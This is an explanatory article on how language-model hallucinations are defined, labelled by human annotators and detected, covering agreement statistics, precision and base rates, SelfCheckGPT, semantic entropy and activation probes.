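# Why language model hallucinations are hard to detect, and how human annotators label them

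## What counts as a hallucination and how detection is measured

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that the documents supplied to the model do not support. Hallucinations occur in summaries, in answers to factual questions, and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Some researchers build automatic detectors that flag doubtful statements. Others have people label the errors in model outputs, because without labels nobody can count hallucinations or tell whether a detector works.

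Suppose a model receives a short source text and a request to describe the bridge in it:

> The Forth Bridge opened in March 1890. It carries two railway tracks across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh.

It produces this answer:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and carries four railway tracks. It is a World Heritage Site. Thomas Telford designed it.

The answer contains four claims, meaning single statements that a reader can check one at a time.

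| Claim | In the source text | Faithful? | True in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1890 | Supported | Yes | Yes |
| It carries four tracks | Contradicted: there are two | No | No |
| It is a World Heritage Site | No mention | No | Yes, since 2015 |
| Thomas Telford designed it | No mention | No | No: John Fowler and Benjamin Baker did |

An output is faithful if the source text supports all its claims, and factually correct if all its claims are true, regardless of what the source says. The last two claims are baseless because the source neither supports nor contradicts them, but only one is false. A faithful claim can also be false, as would happen if the source had misprinted the year as 1980 and the model had copied it.

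Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the standards as two rules for labelling an answer *a* against a reference text *R*, where 1 means "hallucinated" and the symbol ⊨ means "supports":

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

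The first rule flags any unsupported claim, while the second flags only contradicted ones, so the first catches more. Both rules flag the full answer about the bridge. If the answer included only the opening year and the World Heritage listing, the first rule would still flag it but the second would not. Automated labellers sometimes apply the first rule where a benchmark's designers intended the second.

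### Where the distinction came from

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term "hallucination" entered this field through machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. For summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material the source lacks. These correspond roughly to contradicted and baseless claims.

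The examples come from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it identifies him as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary named a "Nigel Goldsmith". The name is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

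Google Research sampled 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They marked every span of words that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article.

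All three annotators agreed that at least one word was hallucinated in 73% to 79% of the machine summaries, depending on the system, and in 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' rate was this high because the BBC sentences serve as introductions to their articles and often include true background that the article never repeats. Intrinsic errors distinguished the journalists from the systems much better, appearing in 7% of the journalists' summaries and 17% to 20% of the systems'.

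Maynez and colleagues then had annotators check the unfaithful machine summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. They report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, and their detailed counts give roughly 90% to 97%, depending on the system. These figures probably overstate how often an added detail was wrong, because annotators judged each summary as a whole, and it counted as factual only if all three judged it true. One of the paper's example summaries correctly added the year 2016, which the article omits, but was still not factual because it also named a nonexistent MP, Zac Goldwin.

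The usual automatic score at the time, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. It tracked the labels poorly. Its rank correlation with faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ordering. A classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached 0.43. Word overlap fails because one wrong name barely reduces it. A summary stating that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor scored 45.7 for single-word overlap, about four points below one whose main error was calling Zac Goldsmith a former candidate.

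These results come from small systems from 2020, tested on a dataset that makes embellishment likely, so the percentages are of little use for judging current models. Later labelling projects continued to mark spans and use the two types of error.

As models began answering questions without a source text, researchers extended the term "hallucination" to cover false statements. Some definitions now include both falsehood and unfaithfulness to a source. *HAD* (2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations, defines them as output that looks credible but is either incorrect or unfaithful to its context. Combining the two standards does not settle cases where they conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call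 this a hallucination, while someone studying open-ended question answering might not.

They would require the designers of a test to state what counts as the truth, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Taken literally, this definition is narrower than the 2020 one. Judged only against the source text, the Telford claim would be unknown rather than hallucinated, unless the designers count claims absent from the source as false.

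*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Most checked outputs against the input text. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, eleven left it unclear what the annotators had checked against, and five gave no definition. A reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the annotators used.

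### Why the errors are hard to find

Hallucinations read like correct text. Telford was a famous builder of bridges, many of them in Scotland, so his name fits the sentence about as well as the correct names would. Training does not necessarily penalize such errors. Maynez and colleagues point out that summarization systems learn to make the words of the reference summary probable, and that text inconsistent with the source can still be fairly probable under the model. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, plotted answers by their numerical representations in another language model. Hallucinations that models had produced without being told to were mixed in with the sound answers, while those written on instruction were separate from them.

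Hallucinations are uncommon in everyday use, and short. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of real ChatGPT use with web search available, shows that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims in reasoning mode were incorrect. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and rates have probably fallen since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than the preceding model, though it measured this on conversations that users had flagged for errors, where rates are much higher than in normal traffic. In the main dataset of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), only 2.4% of tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) begin a hallucination.

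Errors also differ in the evidence needed to catch them. Anyone with the source text can catch the wrong number of tracks, but catching the Telford error takes an encyclopedia or a reader who already knows the answer. People often ask a model because they don't know. Having the source is not always enough. Chen and colleagues compare finding a subtle error when the source is long to finding a needle in a haystack, and say that even the most vigilant annotators may miss it.

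The output also doesn't reliably show where a statement came from. The year 1890 was in the source text, while "Telford" came from patterns learned in training. The model generated both the same way, one word piece at a time, and the finished sentences look alike. Asking for a citation helps only if someone checks it, because the model generates the citation too.

Detectors differ in how much information about the model they can use. Black-box detection uses only the model's input and output, for instance by asking the same question several times and measuring how far the answers agree. White-box detection uses numbers inside the model, such as its activations, which are the values it computes at each layer as it processes a token. Customers of a commercial model usually get only its text, so white-box methods are mostly available to the developer and to people working with models whose internals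 are public. Neither kind of detector should have access to the reference answers in a test set, because those are used to make the labels that score it.

### What annotators label

Annotators read outputs and label them according to written instructions. In the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, the annotators were most often students or crowd workers, and experts were almost as common. When annotators disagree, some projects take a majority vote and others send the item to another reviewer, which is called adjudication.

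The instructions must fix the unit that receives a label, and the choice changes the numbers a good deal. Take the answer about the bridge again, judged for faithfulness:

- Whole response: one label, "hallucinated", so the error rate is 100%.
- Sentence: all three sentences contain something unsupported, so the rate is again 100%, even though half of the first sentence is fine.
- Claim: three of four claims are unsupported, or 75%.
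- Span: an annotator who marks "four", "World Heritage Site" and "Thomas Telford" has marked 6 of 21 words, or 29%. One who marks "four railway tracks" and the whole of the last two sentences has marked 13, or 62%.

Labeling a whole response is quick but does not show the reader where the error is. Marking spans does, but annotators may disagree about where an error begins and ends. Labeling individual claims avoids this boundary problem, but someone has to extract the claims first, and Liu and colleagues warn against changing "X is likely true" to "X is true" during extraction. Among the 64 evaluations in the survey, sorting outputs into categories was the most common method (28 papers), followed by rating scales (14) and spans (12).

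For o3, an older reasoning model in the same ChatGPT chart, OpenAI reports that 12.7% of claims are incorrect and 22.0% of responses contain at least one major incorrect claim. Both figures are hallucination rates for the same model on the same kind of traffic.

### Scoring a detector

Once labels exist, a detector's flags can be compared with them. Researchers normally treat the hallucinated items as the positive class, as *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) does, and report three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

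$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A detector that catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will still raise mostly false alarms if only 5% of answers are hallucinated. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 40 of the 50 hallucinated ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, so its precision is about 30% and its F1 score is 0.43. Accuracy would hide this problem, because the detector is right on 89.5% of answers. It would also rank the detector below one that never flags anything, which is right on 95%.

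The low precision comes from the scarcity of errors. Keep the detector as it is, change only the share of bad answers, and the picture is quite different:

| Hallucinated answers per 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 350 | 280 | 65 | 81% | 0.81 |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 0.84 |

A detector's precision on a test set can be misleading because test sets are much richer in errors than ordinary use. Overlooking this difference is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to neglect how common a condition is when interpreting a positive test. The four sets of document-based answers that Chen and colleagues compare contain between 29% and 50% hallucinations. If a detector has respectable precision on any of them, most of its alarms could still be false where the true rate is 5%. Alongside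 precision and recall, *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports the average number of false alarms per generated text, which is closer to what a user would notice.

Some scores, such as AUROC, do not change with the base rate of errors, which can make a detector look better than it is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound item, with 0.5 as chance. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), citing earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier, notes that precision-based summaries do depend on the base rate. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, on the dataset where 2.4% of tokens begin a hallucination, a simple detector that ignores context reached an AUROC of 0.900, which looks excellent. Its PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, was only 0.330, and the paper's stronger detector reached 0.362.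 Random guessing would get 0.024, so both detectors found a real signal, but these scores do not show that a reader could trust their individual flags.

How much a detector flags also depends on how common hallucinations were in its training data. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector trained on data in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations flagged too much when tested on question-answering data with few hallucinations. Another, trained on summaries with few hallucinations, flagged too little.

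Developers face the same difficulty with their own products. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI re-ran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and used an LLM judge, a language model instructed to look for particular faults, to label the results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the overall rate of fabricated facts was very low and that the judge for that category had lower precision. It notes elsewhere that automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours. A small apparent rise in fabrication could therefore be mostly false alarms.

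### Measuring agreement between annotators

All of these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. The usual check is to have two people label the same items separately and see how often they agree. But raw agreement also has a base-rate problem, because when hallucinations are rare, agreement on the many unflagged answers can hide disagreement about the flagged ones. Suppose two annotators read 100 answers. Both flag the same 5, each flags 5 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

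Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p_e* is the agreement expected if each annotator had placed the same number of flags at random. Since each flags 10% of answers, by chance both would flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so *p_e* is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If the annotators had each flagged half the answers and still disagreed on 10, kappa would have been 0.80.

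By a common convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect. Valjakka and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.808 between two people judging the factual correctness of 300 short answers. Maynez and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators, and got 0.67 to 0.73 for word-by-word labels of hallucination. A high value shows that annotators applied the instructions in the same way, but they may still have missed the same errors.

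Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 27 gave no figure for agreement between annotators, so readers cannot check it. Among the rest, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only 2 low. The reviewers suspect that some teams with poor agreement chose not to publish it.

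## Detecting hallucinations from repeated answers and from internal states

A hallucination rate is an average over many answers, so someone reading a single answer can't use a rate of 5% to determine whether that answer is wrong.

A model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a wrong one that differs by one letter. Models usually choose each word piece by a weighted random draw, so the answer the user sees depends on chance.

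A model can also hallucinate much more on one question than on a similar one. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, using a prompt that changed only the name. They picked subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. GPT-3 made up 32 of the passages entirely but got at least part of the others right. A user could not have told from the prompt which passages would be made up.

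An answer that stays the same over many random draws could still change if the user rewords the question, because rewording changes the model's input and therefore the probabilities of the possible answers. Even an exact translation of the question may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) note in *CrossHallu* that hallucination rates vary substantially between languages and are often higher in languages with fewer resources. Farquhar and colleagues varied only the random draw in their experiments, and they suggest rephrasing the questions as an extension.

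Asking a model whether it is right is only modestly useful for detecting its errors. Farquhar and colleagues labelled 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4 and found 45 of them wrong. They then asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its replies separated wrong claims from right ones less well than comparing repeated answers did. In a more elaborate version, a model sees several of its own answers and then gives a probability that the main one is true. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.698 across six open models and five sets of questions, where 0.5 is guessing. The score seemed to improve with model size. A classifier that predicted errors from the model's internal state did about as well, at 0.687.

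A model's willingness to answer is also weak evidence that its answer is correct. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, so it answered more than half of all the questions incorrectly.

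### SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with fresh samples

Manakul and colleagues start from the idea that a model which has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while an invented detail will change from one attempt to the next. SelfCheckGPT is a black-box method that checks a passage in four steps:

1. The model writes the passage at a temperature of 0, a setting that favours the likeliest words.
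2. The model answers the same prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1, which lets the wording and content vary.
3. A second language model compares each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 samples and decides whether the sample supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The average of the 20 results is the sentence's hallucination score.

In symbols, the score of sentence *i* is

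$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where *N* is the number of samples and *x* is the result for one sample. Suppose the original passage credits the Forth Bridge to Thomas Telford. If 6 of the 20 samples also name Telford and the other 14 name someone else, the sentence scores 0.70. If 19 samples agree that the bridge opened in 1890, that sentence scores 0.05.

The paper also tests four other ways of measuring support. One finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the sentence being checked. Another turns the sentence being checked into multiple-choice questions and tests whether the samples lead to the same answers. The third, which needs the least computation, finds the word in the sentence that occurs least often across the samples. The last uses a classifier trained to recognize when one text contradicts another.

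To test these methods, the researchers had annotators label all 1,908 sentences in the 238 GPT-3 passages. Following a flowchart, the annotators labeled a sentence "major inaccurate" if it was entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the topic, "minor inaccurate" if it was on topic but included something false, and "accurate" otherwise. They labeled 39.9% of the sentences major inaccurate, 33.1% minor inaccurate and 27.0% accurate.

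Only 201 sentences had a second annotator, so most labels depend on one person's judgment. Where two annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label. Cohen's kappa was 0.595 for the three classes and 0.748 when the researchers merged the two inaccurate ones, so annotators agreed more on whether a sentence had an error than on how serious it was.

Because 73% of the sentences contained errors, a detector that guessed at random would get a PR-AUC of 73 out of 100 for finding them. The researchers therefore added a harder task, finding the major errors in passages that GPT-3 had not made up entirely. Random guessing would score about 30 on that task.

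| Method | Any error | Major errors in partly sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| Most similar sentence | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 40.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Language model as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 |

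Much of the judge's high score of 93.4 came from how common errors were. On the harder task, it did clearly better than chance but was far from reliable. It was better at ranking whole passages, where the average score of a passage's sentences had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels, compared with at most 0.58 for GPT-3's token probabilities.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the model's 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The judge's score on the harder task rose from 53 to 65, so the judge caught errors with this paragraph that it had missed with the samples.

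The method takes a lot of computation. The passages average eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 samples takes 160 judgements per passage, on top of generating the samples. Using four samples instead of 20 lost little accuracy. The passages were short, at about 185 tokens, so the scores may not carry over to long documents.

*FactSelfCheck* (2025) also uses repeated sampling but scores individual facts instead of sentences. It either compares the facts directly with the samples or first turns the texts into networks of linked facts. In its tests, fact-level scores helped a model correct its errors significantly more than sentence-level scores did.

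### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

A model can give the same answer in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris." Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to measure how much its answers vary in meaning, ignoring changes in phrasing.

They aim at what they call confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the changing answers about sotorasib. The procedure first samples ten answers to a question. A language model then compares them in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step calculates the entropy of the groups:

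$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the probability of a meaning *c*. The main version of the method estimates it from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version estimates it from the share of answers in each group. This version needs only the text of the answers and performs about as well.

Suppose that ten answers to "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" fall into three groups. Six name Fowler and Baker, three name Telford and one names Isambard Kingdom Brunel. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

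$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90$$

Some other splits give a sense of the scale:

| How the ten answers split | H |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so H would still be 0.90 if six of the ten answers had named Telford and three had named Fowler and Baker. A high value means the model's answers to the question may be unreliable, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

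If all ten answers name Telford, they form one group with a share of 1, and H is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score. Semantic entropy therefore misses any error that a model repeats consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is not meant for such errors. SelfCheckGPT also misses them, because 20 samples that repeat a mistake all support it.

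The grouping can also cause false alarms. The researchers repeatedly asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups and so treated the answers as likely confabulations, though either would satisfy most people.

The main experiments covered trivia, general knowledge, questions typed into Google, life sciences and school arithmetic. GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgement. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Precision would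 therefore be lower in everyday use.

Longer texts need extra steps. For the GPT-4 biographies, a model split each text into claims and, for each claim, wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered every question three times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the six questions. This requires 18 new answers per claim, or 126 for a typical biography with seven claims. Most mistakes in the procedure came from questions that did not address the claim's main point.

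Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a main type of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other types too. But they trained the classifier on 400 examples per dataset, so it may have lost because it had too little data.

### Re-tests with better labels

A detector's score depends on the labels used to test it. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE, the measure of word overlap that correlated poorly with faithfulness in the 2020 summarization study. They count a model's answer as hallucinated if its overlap with a short reference answer is below 0.3.

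Labelling answers by their ROUGE score goes wrong even in simple cases. If the reference answer is "1890" and the model writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", only one of the model's six words matches. The ROUGE score is 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or 0.29, so the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. A wrong answer can also be labelled correct, since "March 1880" scores 0.50 against the reference "March 1890".

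*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, with human labels. Three people judged each of 200 answers by Mistral-7B to real Google queries, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.799. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinated were wrong according to the human labels, compared with 74% for the LLM judge. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

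The study then scored six detectors with each kind of label, and four of them illustrate the problem well. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions, while Eigenscore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal states. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B on the Google queries.

| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With labels from the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
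| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy goes from last of the four to first. The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but this divides the loss by the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score. Mistral on this dataset is also the worst case. With Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity and semantic entropy scored about the same on average under both kinds of label.

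Much of the inflation comes from answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were right, so a detector that reacts to long answers would appear to find hallucinations. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Giving the models five example answers made their replies more like the reference answers and narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels.

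Answer length still helped to identify wrong answers when the judge supplied the labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For Llama, the spread of the lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy requires ten samples and many comparisons, so it should beat a word count by more than this.

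These findings do not undermine the original semantic entropy result, since Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for their labels. Semantic entropy works less well on long answers. Obeso and colleagues adapted it to paragraphs written by Llama-3.3-70B and measured an AUROC of 0.71 on general topics and 0.60 on medical ones, compared with 0.81 on short trivia answers.

### Looking inside the model with a probe

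White-box detectors, which read a model's internal activations, may catch some of the errors that the model repeats. Comparing answers cannot distinguish ten identical wrong answers from ten identical right ones, but the activations could still differ between the two cases.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input and estimates whether the text is hallucinated. A linear probe takes the several thousand activations that one layer produces at a token, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

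$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

In this formula, **h** is the list of activations at token *i*, **w** holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until the probe gives high values on hallucinations and low values on sound text, so it needs labelled examples of both. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

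Obeso and colleagues built a detector to flag false names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They asked models for long, detailed answers on biographies, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates and similar items in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so some true but obscure details were probably mislabelled.

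The training data contained about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. A marked item is often longer than the error in it. For example, only the final digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. Training therefore gradually shifted its emphasis to the most suspicious token in each item, and an item's final score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

| Method, on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC | Errors caught at a 10% false alarm rate |
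|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with added weights | 0.90 | 72% |

The last version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. The researchers could limit this change with a penalty during training, but this made detection slightly worse.

The accuracy of the labels limits how reliable these figures are. A person who independently checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

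Suppose an answer contains 50 names and dates, and 5 are wrong. At the settings in the table, the best probe would catch three or four of the errors but also flag four or five of the 45 correct items, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

Obeso and colleagues tested using the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" whenever a score rose too high. On SimpleQA this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the probe too unreliable for a real product. The probe is also designed to detect invented items, but many errors link real ones incorrectly. For example, Thomas Telford and the Forth Bridge both existed, so an answer that wrongly links them contains no invented name. The labels sometimes covered a longer phrase in such cases, but not consistently.

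### Whether probes work on new data

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data. This may be a sign of hallucination or something that only correlates with it in that dataset.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that a detector can score well on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based outputs with human labels, just by recognizing the task. RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarizing and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text outputs, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The data-to-text prompts contain a distinctive data format, which a linear probe recognized from the model's activations without error.

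The researchers wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, then a leading detector based on internal signals, had an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.746, depending on the version. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC was much lower, at 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, the last of which is worse than guessing.

A simple linear probe reached 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole. The researchers then took five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55, with the linear probe falling to 0.51 and ReDeEP to 0.52. Linear probes trained on one of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested on another also scored near chance, from 0.45 to 0.56.

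Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar decline in 2024 when they trained their classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled training examples. But methods that need no training can still depend on their settings. On the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

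Results for other languages are more mixed. Alansari and colleagues trained detectors on signals from six models as they answered questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. GPT-4o labelled the answers. The table compares AUROC on the Arabic questions for detectors trained in each language.

| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
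|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 |

For Phi-4-mini and Aya, detectors trained on English worked almost as well on Arabic as detectors trained on Arabic. For ALLaM and SILMA, which focus on Arabic, the detectors trained on English did no better than guessing. Alansari and colleagues suggest that Phi-4-mini and Aya represent the two languages in more similar ways. That can't be the whole explanation, because Aya's detector scored only 0.57 on English when trained on Arabic, compared with 0.83 when trained on English.

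The same study also tested detectors trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA on HalluScore, a harder set of Arabic questions, and they did surprisingly well. The detector for Aya reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 when it was trained on HalluScore. But nearly all the answers to the HalluScore questions were hallucinated. Some of the reported F1 scores match those of a detector that flags every answer, which would mean that only 12 of Aya's 206 test answers and 9 of Phi-4-mini's were free of hallucinations. An AUROC based on so few non-hallucinated answers could easily be off by several points.

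### Broader training data and newer methods

Broader training data seems to help. Obeso and colleagues tested their linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B on medical questions, a topic absent from its training data, and it had an AUROC of 0.87, the same as on familiar topics. Claude had labelled the medical answers as well as the training data, so the probe could have scored well partly by learning Claude's labelling habits. That explanation is less likely for the probe's result on mathematics problems. The probe was trained only on names, dates and similar details, yet it distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

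The type of training data mattered more than the amount. Probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes on short trivia questions. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind probes trained on long answers when tested on long answers, however many trivia questions the researchers added. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

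Probes also work better when they read more of the answer. Many earlier probes read one fixed position, such as the last token, and can miss an error in the middle of a long text. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, built a probe that extracts 256 features from every token and keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer. On answers of around 740 tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 for Llama-3.3-70B, while probes that read a single position scored between 0.49 and 0.65. It typically added 0.5% to the response time. Another method, which also samples extra answers, took 7 to 34 times as long on short questions. These comparisons used training and test answers from the same dataset, so they did not test for the transfer problem that Dubanowska and colleagues found.

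A linear probe generally can't be reused on a new model, because its weights refer to particular activations in the original model, and the same position in another model's list of activations may represent something unrelated. One workaround is to run the new model's text through the original model and apply the probe there. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when used this way, but it requires running a second language model alongside the first.

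In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to build a detector that works directly on the internals of models it has never seen. The detector uses attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and heads with similar roles sit in different places in different models. For one hallucinated token, an attention-based warning signal in Llama-2-7B barely correlated with the signal at the same positions in Mistral-7B (0.04). LEMON therefore treats the heads in each layer as an unordered set, so their order does not affect its output.

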